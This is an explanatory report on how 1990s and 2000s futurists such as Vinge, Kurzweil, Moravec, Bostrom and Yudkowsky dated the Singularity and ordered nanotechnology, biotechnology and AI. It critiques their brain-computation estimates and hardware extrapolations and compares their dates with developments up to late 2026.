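# Early Singularity Timelines: How Writers of the 1990s and 2000s Ordered Nanotechnology, Biotechnology and AI

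## What the Singularity meant, and what a timeline claimed

The Singularity is a predicted point at which technology, above all greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world in ways that people living before it cannot foresee. Between the late 1980s and the late 2000s, a small circle of writers, most of them in the United States, argued that this point was a few decades away. They expected three technologies to bring it about: biotechnology, artificial intelligence, and molecular nanotechnology, which means building things by placing molecules precisely with molecular machines. They disagreed about the order. Some expected nanotechnology first, with AI as one of its products. Others expected AI first, or thought that the three would speed one another up. Several founded organisations and set themselves deadlines because of these forecasts.

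### Three meanings of one word

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the word "singularity" to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress and "some essential singularity" that human history seemed to be approaching. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described something more specific, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

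The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge joined the word to Good's idea. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) defined the event by its cause, the creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He thought that von Neumann had meant only normal progress, and that progress without superhuman minds would yield "a glut of technical riches" but no Singularity.

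By 2007 people were using "Singularity" in so many ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the main figures in this report, sorted the uses into three schools. In an essay for the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he gave each school a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

He named the first school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which allow a forecaster to date future inventions with fair precision. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.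 He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he put the doubling to direct use. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil accepted the figure as a measure of the work remaining at the current rate, then answered that accelerating progress would get through it in twenty-five calendar years. (A steady doubling every ten years gives nearer thirty. The discrepancy is small beside the difficulty of saying what a "year of progress" measures.)

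The Event Horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which light cannot escape. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future becomes strange in kind and not just in degree. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything past that point, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as clever as that mind. Yudkowsky named Vinge as the school's advocate and illustrated the claim with chess, where anyone who could predict the moves of the computer Deep Blue could play as well as it did.

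Not everyone accepted the strong version. Vinge's readers argued over it in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in radical future technology, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve the exchange. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, discussed the common comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. He pointed out that insects understand nothing of human society, yet butterflies avoid humans and lice live off them, so a crude model can still get a few useful things right. This seems a fair reply to the claim of total unpredictability, though it doesn't refute the core claim.

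Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom does in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises very rapidly to superintelligence, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

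Yudkowsky's main point was that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curves to 2099, through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. One denies that anybody can predict that far ahead, and the other expects progress to depart from the curve once faster minds are doing the research. Only the strong form of Accelerating Change comes with a method for producing dates, so members of the other schools had to borrow it. Vinge did so when he derived a window of 2005 to 2030 from the trend in computer hardware. His paper also describes intelligent machines creating more intelligent ones on ever-shorter time scales, so it contains something of all three schools, and Yudkowsky's division therefore works better for classifying arguments than for classifying people.

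### The convergence view

None of the three schools is about particular technologies, and much of the writing of the time was. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, noted that opinions varied about the leading mechanism, and among the candidates he listed the convergence of computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology, "each accelerating the other". That is the convergence view: the Singularity comes from several technologies speeding one another up, and not from AI alone. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student and prominent transhumanist, gave a definition in the same spirit, which Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity* page reproduces. He described a sudden acceleration of humanity's self-guided development, "powered by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI, and perhaps uploading". (Uploading means scanning a brain and running the result as software.)

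This is easily confused with a different idea, that several separate technologies could each lead to superhuman intelligence. Vinge listed four ways to reach it: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that does so together with its users, an interface that joins person and machine very closely, and biological improvement of the human mind. Only the first three depend on better computer hardware. The Singularity Institute's newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004) likewise described several independent technologies heading towards smarter-than-human intelligence, some likely to arrive much earlier than others.

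Vinge gave the number of separate roads to the Singularity as a reason for confidence that it would happen at all, since a single blocked road would hardly matter. If the technologies converge instead, each success brings the others closer, which is a reason to expect the Singularity soon, but any technology that stalls also holds the rest back.

### What the technologies were

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the case for molecular nanotechnology in 1986, in *Engines of Creation*. He argued that existing industry handles atoms in bulk; even the transistors of the 1980s each contained trillions of atoms. Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the book's online reissue, describes a technology that would place atoms and molecules individually. Its central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that holds a workpiece, brings reactive molecules to chosen spots on it, and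 bonds them in place under the control of a program. An assembler could make almost any stable structure that someone could design, including more assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical work on the subject, notes that Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything that might exist, although he used the heading "Universal Assemblers" in his popular book.

Drexler's route to the assembler began in biology. Genetic engineers could already make DNA with a chosen sequence, and cells could already use DNA to make proteins. The next step was to design new proteins that fold predictably. He considered this easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, since a designer can choose proteins whose folding is easier to predict. Designed proteins would then serve as the parts of small programmable machines, which would build the assemblers, tougher machines made of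 materials such as ceramic, metal and diamond. He cited the ribosome as evidence that all this was possible, since it is a working programmable molecular machine that builds proteins in cells from instructions stored on RNA.

The ribosome proves that such machines can exist, but it is much weaker evidence that a general-purpose one can, and it gives no indication of how long the work would take. Bostrom (1998), in *What Is Transhumanism?*, called building the first assembler very hard and described two approaches, engineered proteins and microscope probes that push atoms about on a surface. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley denied that non-biological assemblers were possible. By 2005, as Bostrom reported, governments and companies were spending billions on "nanotechnology", but little of that work concerned assemblers. Bostrom, a sympathiser, also wrote that no published technical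 critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but the absence of a refutation does not demonstrate that the reasoning is correct.

Drexler expected the first great product of assemblers to be the nanocomputer, a computer with molecule-sized parts. He worked out a purely mechanical version to show how far computers could shrink. With a billion bytes of storage, it would fit in a box a thousandth of a millimetre wide, about the size of a bacterium. Mechanical signals move some 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth as far to travel, so the delay would be roughly a tenth as long. He thought electronic nanocomputers would run thousands of times faster than the microcomputers of the 1980s, or even hundreds of thousands of times faster. Anyone who thought AI was limited mainly by computing power therefore had a reason to care about assemblers.

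"Biotechnology" was a looser term. For most of these writers it meant ambitious medicine. Bostrom looked forward to gene therapy that would block ageing and stimulate the body's own repair, and to drugs and gene therapies that would change mood and personality. Kurzweil's chapter on "GNR" (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) puts gene therapy, cell therapies, therapeutic cloning and the reversal of ageing under genetics. Vinge was interested in enhancing intelligence, and even proposed experiments that would give developing animal brains access to simulated neural structures. Drexler saw biotechnology as the first set of tools for making molecular machines. A forecast that "biotechnology comes first" could therefore refer to longer lives, cleverer people, or tools for building molecular machines.

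### Who the forecasters were and where they met

Most of them knew one another. In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Two years later Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine whose title they coined as an opposite to "entropy", and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, whose email forum was the Extropians list. Bostrom, who helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, wrote that many people first met these ideas on the list, and that the best discussion there was well ahead of anything in print. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* gave members a common reading list of ten books, including *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

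In June 1999 Alex Heard, an editor at Wired magazine, wrote to the list about a planned issue on futurism. He asked why life extension, personal flying machines and other such technologies had not arrived, and when they would. *Re: Question from Wired magazine* (Lorrey, 1999) was one member's reply.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported complaints that the Extropians gave too little time to practical matters, and announced a separate list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. Another list, SL4, carried its first message in February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised to grade how futuristic an idea a person can consider calmly. He placed genetic engineering and medical immortality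 at level two, nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI at level three, and the Singularity at level four. The scale ranks ideas by how startling they are and does not predict when they will arrive, but its order is much the same as in several of the forecasts.

The groups overlapped heavily. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* introduces Yudkowsky as one of the institute's Senior Associates. The Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first online chat. Kurzweil gave a keynote talk at an Extropy Institute conference in 2001, and he thanked More and Moravec for checking parts of his 2005 book. These writers had read the same books and argued with the same people, so when several of them agreed about what was coming, their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been among strangers.

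### Date, order and dependence

The 1998 argument about Vinge ended in some exasperation. Robin Hanson, an economist on the list, had tried to hold everyone to Vinge's own concept and analysis. Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and progress after it will be harder to understand. Hanson concluded that the concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were separate from it and Vinge was not willing to defend them. Hanson made the same complaint about Drexler and nanotechnology.

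Hanson had separated an idea from its timing. A timeline requires further distinctions, because a writer can make three kinds of claim in it at once.

A date in a timeline is a claim about when a technology will arrive. In 1986, Drexler wrote that assemblers and related technologies would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or between 1996 and 2036.

An order of arrival is a claim about which technologies will come before others, regardless of when they arrive. In January 1999 Bryan Moss, a member of the Extropians list, asked the others how the next few major technologies would turn out, with "No dates or predictions". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Major Technologies*, named collaborative filtering (software that pools many people's judgements) as the next big thing, but he also gave a timeframe, saying that a "major storm" was likely within fifteen years.

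A dependence is a claim that one technology needs another, or would come much faster with its help. Bostrom's remark that uploading would probably require mature nanotechnology is an example, and it contains no date.

A forecast can be right about the date of a technology but wrong about the order in which technologies arrive or which ones depend on others. An invented forecast from 1995 illustrates this: "Human-level AI will arrive in 2020. A cure for ageing will come before it. The AI will need nanocomputers to run on." We can compare it with three imagined histories.

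- AI arrives in 2020, on ordinary chips, and people still age. The date was right, and the order and the dependence were wrong.
- A cure for ageing arrives in 2040 and AI in 2050, again on ordinary chips. Only the order was right.
- AI arrives in 2050, after decades of failure on ordinary chips, as soon as engineers can build nanocomputers. People still age. Only the dependence was right.

The claims in the example are separate because they concern different pairs of technologies. When a claim about order and a claim about dependence concern the same pair, they constrain each other. If AI cannot exist without nanocomputers, nanocomputers must come first, so an AI that arrived without them would disprove both claims. But nanocomputers coming first would not prove that AI depends on them, since they might contribute nothing to it. The weaker claim that nanocomputers would greatly speed up AI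 could still be true if AI arrived before them, since it might have come sooner with their help.

The three kinds of claim also differ in how easily they can be checked. A predicted date is easy to check if the forecaster clearly defined what was to arrive. A prediction of "nanotechnology by 2010" was right if the word covers any work with very small particles, but wrong if it means assemblers. A predicted order can be checked once one of the two technologies has appeared. A claim that one technology depends on help from another is the hardest to judge, because it requires working out what would have happened without that help.

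Some dates were targets rather than predictions. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called his document an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than what would probably happen. Its target year was a deadline he thought his side had to meet, and he said explicitly that it was not the most likely year.

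## Dating AI from trends in computing power

Writers who tried to predict when AI would arrive, rather than only set a deadline for it, mostly did the same calculation. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the trend in computing power per dollar to find the year when a machine at some chosen price would match it. They assumed that suitable software would exist by about that time. The estimate and the extrapolation are arithmetic on rough data. The assumption about software affects the predicted date at least as much, and much less evidence supported it.

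### How much computing the brain does

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who wrote *Mind Children*, came to the method because his computers were too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s a mainframe could not manage simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec thought the field needed faster computers, and tried to work out how much faster.

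Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits, which gave about 10¹² operations per second. For *Mind Children* (1988), he started again from the retina, nerve tissue whose job resembles something robots already did, and got 10¹³ for the whole brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec 1998) raised the figure to 10¹⁴.

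- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Scaling up by size assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and nobody knew whether it did. The resulting estimate is also for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate one.

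Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

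Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence*, took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's signaling rate. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits. The product is roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom thought the true figure might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

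Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by a factor of 10,000, from Moravec's 1988 figure to Bostrom's upper bound. If computing power doubles every year, that gap shifts the forecast date by only about thirteen years. Kurzweil made the same point, that an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by relatively few years. This argument holds as long as the doubling continues, but it does not address the worry that the brain's speed is the wrong thing to measure.

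### Reading off the year

Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. The amount doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to exceed it within ten years. But he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were plentiful. He therefore dated human-level AI to the 2020s, when he expected that much computing power to cost about $1,000.

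In 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later his target was ten times the power for a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, yet his predicted date hardly changed. Computer prices had fallen faster than he expected, which happened to offset the increase in his estimate of the brain's computing power. The agreement between his two predictions is therefore weaker evidence for the date than it appears.

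Bostrom estimated when the best supercomputer in the world, whatever it cost, would match the brain's computing power. In December 1997 the best machine ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower estimate for the brain and about sixteen short of the upper one. If computing power doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers had such machines to experiment with.

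Kurzweil believed that the doubling time for computing power was shrinking. By his count, it had fallen from three years in the first half of the twentieth century to two years, and then to one. He attributed this to feedback, since better computers help people design still better ones and spending on computers also grows. He fitted a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. On this curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain in 2023 and that of ten billion brains, roughly the human race, in 2049. If growth had stayed at the curve's rate in 2000, the first date would be about 2028 and the second about 2068, so the assumption of a shrinking doubling time matters more for the later date.

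All three men knew that silicon chips could not shrink forever. Bostrom thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had little predictive value beyond about fifteen years. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. Moravec pointed out that experienced engineers had given detailed reasons in the mid-1970s why progress was about to stop, and that chips had then improved faster than before. He also thought that humanlike robots would probably arrive without molecular computers, so his forecast, unlike some others of the period, did not depend on them.

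### Where the software would come from

Moravec based his expectation that the software would arrive on the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet AI programs still ran at about a million instructions per second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect, because AI researchers' budgets had shrunk as fast as computers improved. After 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 one program proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. This history suggests that slow hardware held AI back for thirty years, but it can't show whether hardware would remain the main obstacle afterwards.

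Moravec also expected most of a program's knowledge to come from learning. He described large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those that would fit in a robot, processing huge sets of training data and distilling the results into programs for many individual machines. Companies now build language models in much the same way, although he had robots in mind.

Bostrom proposed to copy the brain's learning methods. He cited an experiment that redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, where the region developed sensitivity to visual features. If cortex is that flexible, he reasoned, evolution cannot have hard-wired much into it, and neuroscientists might need to discover only a few learning rules and a rough starting architecture. He offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, or about 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard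 method for training artificial neural networks, including today's largest models, would be enough, since it worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly.

Kurzweil, too, considered hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to reverse engineer the brain with ever better scanners, and eventually with billions of robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries.

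In 1993, Vinge used the trend in hardware to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence to between 2005 and 2030, without making his own estimate of the brain's computing power. He said he would be surprised if it came outside that window, and he gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. He expected software to cause delay because writing it would take many false starts, so machines would probably not become self-aware until the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

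Most participants at a workshop that the Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992 favored a range close to Vinge's, agreeing with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, so that the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never come if the minority was right. He stated more plainly than most of these forecasters what would prove him wrong: hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required.

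The assumption that software keeps pace with hardware had an early test. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain and within Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. Bostrom recorded this in a postscript and noted that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. He had allowed up to ten years for researchers to get such machines, however, and most of that time remained. In another postscript, in March 2008, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent and explained that he had meant only to set out the case for an early date.

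### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He defined human-level AI as a computer that passes the Turing test, in which human judges hold text conversations and try to tell the computer from the people. He thought the hardware and software would both be ready by the end of the 2020s.

The calculation behind Kurzweil's 2045 date compares machine computing with human thought as a whole. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it from his 2005 book.

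1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will be spending at least a trillion (10¹²) dollars a year on computing.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, about as much as the whole human race.
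4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. A trillion dollars will then buy 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil judged that human intelligence would not have expanded profoundly enough by the early 2030s to count as the Singularity, but would have by the mid-2040s. As AI Impacts objected, it is unclear why a machine population equal to humanity would not be disruptive enough, or why a factor of a billion is the right place to draw the line. The figure might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should already have happened. A threshold a thousand times lower would bring the Singularity forward by only about four years, because the calculation has price-performance improving a billionfold in about thirteen years, or doubling roughly every five months. That pace is a much bolder assumption than Moravec's twelve-month doubling.

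AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil's comparison uses the computing power that factories produce in a year, when it should use the power of all the machines then in use. It conceded that the two numbers are probably similar, since hardware lasts only a few years. If each year's output is about five times the last, as Kurzweil's own growth rates imply, all older machines together add only about a quarter to the latest year's output.

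A more serious gap concerns software. Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that working models of the brain soon followed. AI Impacts replied that this shows at most that software will improve quickly in some sense. Kurzweil's argument doesn't convert the doublings into a number of years, so we can't tell whether the software would be ready when the hardware was.

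### When AIs do the research

Kurzweil's curve continues smoothly from human-level machines in the 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky thought it should bend sharply upwards as soon as machines could do research. He first made this argument in 1996, as a teenager, and kept revising it. Yudkowsky (2001) asked in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* what happens to a two-year doubling time when the researchers are computers. Papworth (2005) quoted his answer in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

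Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4 years.

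After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. Ten doublings make computers 1,024 times as fast and leave about a day and a half of the four years. Infinitely many doublings fit into the remaining time, so in this calculation computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Physical limits would prevent this in any real computer, but a series that stopped after twenty doublings would still make computers about a million times as fast in under four years.

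Yudkowsky's figure of four years assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. If each takes *r* times as much thought, and the researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, then each doubling takes *r*/2 times as long as the one before. For any *r* below 2, the total is 2/(1 − *r*/2) years, which is four years when *r* = 1 and eight when *r* = 1.5. At *r* = 2 the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra thought required, so every doubling takes two years and no runaway occurs. There was some reason to think that *r* was above 1. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new chip took about 400 engineers, that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, and that such figures had been rising for years.

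Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalled asking Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004 why Moore's law would stay on the same track for decades once AIs thought thousands of times faster than the human researchers who had produced it. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research was what would keep it on track. This comes close to assuming that *r* is 2 in the series. The position is coherent, but his curve doesn't establish it, because all its data come from the period when people did the research.

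The series also counts only the time spent thinking and leaves out the time needed to build factories and power stations. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, but much of what limited the supply of computing was physical. According to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026), the International Energy Agency blamed delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Better designs might eventually ease some of these shortages, but designers working twice as fast would not halve them.

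Yudkowsky used the usual method, combining then-current computing speeds and doubling time with an estimate of the brain's processing power, and found that the numbers matched in 2021. The plain reading is that computers equal the brain in that year, which would put the end of the series in 2025. He added that he would personally like to do it sooner. The 2021 date may come from a revision rather than the 1996 text.

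### Objections to the method

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, criticised the habit of extending past trends and denied that technological change was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and in those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve. He thought Moore's law had held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. If so, its success gives no reason to expect similar trends in fields without such a plan.

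Nordmann's example was the brain-computer interface. People could send 2 bits per minute to a computer by thought in 2002, and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected such communication to be as fast as speech by 2020. He replied that the numbers left out what really limited the technology, the intense concentration needed to send each bit. Removing that limit would require a much better understanding of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and a graph of transmission rates doesn't show when that will come.

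In the comments beneath the article, one reader, TomC, replied that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence for the Singularity, and that the real question is whether people can assemble enough processing power to make an AI that improves itself. This is a good defence of Moravec and Bostrom, who extrapolated little except computing power. It helps Kurzweil less, because his argument about software went from better brain scans to an understanding of the brain, the kind of step Nordmann warned against with his example.

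Yudkowsky's criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* goes deeper, because it would apply even if every curve continued perfectly. He wrote it as a series of imaginary conversations, one of them with Moravec in 1988, and remarked in passing that the method had also failed for a certain teenager, meaning himself. He argued that the date of AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which people can plot and extend;
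- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to quantify;
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge, about which we know almost nothing.

Since knowledge only accumulates, the computing power that an AI requires falls every year, while the available computing power rises. Somebody builds the AI at some point after the two meet, but nobody can plot the requirement. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution used, and engineers use different methods. Yudkowsky compared dating AI from the brain's computing power to dating it from the brain's electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

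Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replied, reasonably, that evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as evolution needed should be able to arrange it at least as well, perhaps after a delay. Yudkowsky answered that by the same reasoning, existing supercomputers should have matched spiders in vision and agility better than they did. He also treated Moravec's date as 2010, when supercomputers were due to reach 10¹³ operations per second. That is harsh, since Moravec's own summary of the 1988 book puts a $10,000 machine of that power in about 2020 or 2030, but Yudkowsky's central objection doesn't depend on the date.

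### The dates against December 2026

The hardware trend held up well. Grace (2015) estimated that computing cost about three times what Moravec's graph implied for 2015, a delay of less than two years on a curve that doubles yearly. The levelling-off that Vinge had said would be a sign of failure had not happened by 2015.

By late 2026 AI could do some intellectual work better than any person. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

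AI was still unreliable at some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models also judged research poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether they could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people.

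Moravec anticipated some of this unevenness. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did reach theorem proving before vision, but they reached social interaction, at least in text, much earlier than his map suggests. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within fifty years, by about 2048. He predicted affordable hardware in the 2020s, but did not promise that machines would match people at everything as soon as they had it.

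Machines surpass people at particular tasks, but the general superhuman intelligence that Vinge predicted has not arrived, and his window has four years left. Yudkowsky's date of 2021 has passed, as has 2025, the date his series implies.

The forecasters measured hardware, which has been the smaller source of recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year, while the fastest hardware trend in the 1990s was a doubling each year. This supports Yudkowsky's objection that the amount of hardware an AI needs is not fixed.

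The brain estimates also left out the computation needed for training. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In thirty years, a brain would perform about 10²³ operations at Moravec's rate of 10¹⁴ per second, or about 2 × 10²⁵ at Kurzweil's rate of 2 × 10¹⁶. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore equals thirty years of computation by a thousand brains using Moravec's figure, but by only five using Kurzweil's. The two best-known brain estimates give such different answers that neither can settle much.

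Hardware still mattered, which may partly justify the method. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. Cheaper computing would then lead to better software, as Moravec had observed in the 1990s. If so, the brain-based dates fell within a few decades of powerful AI because cheaper computing sped up research, and the comparison with the brain had little to do with it.

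Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps his dates of 2029 and 2045, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. Most forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2047. These dates are about twenty years later than Kurzweil's 2029, but part of the gap comes from the different milestones, since a machine could pass for human in conversation without matching top professionals at their work. The institute ran its poll in April and May, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

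### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil bet on his 2029 date against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of that year. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

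*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text message. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

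Other tests have been easier. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the result, posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Later results are much stronger. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges compared a person with a machine and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The researchers had told the model to adopt a persona, and its success rate fell sharply without that instruction. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled the judges 23 per cent of the time in the same experiment.

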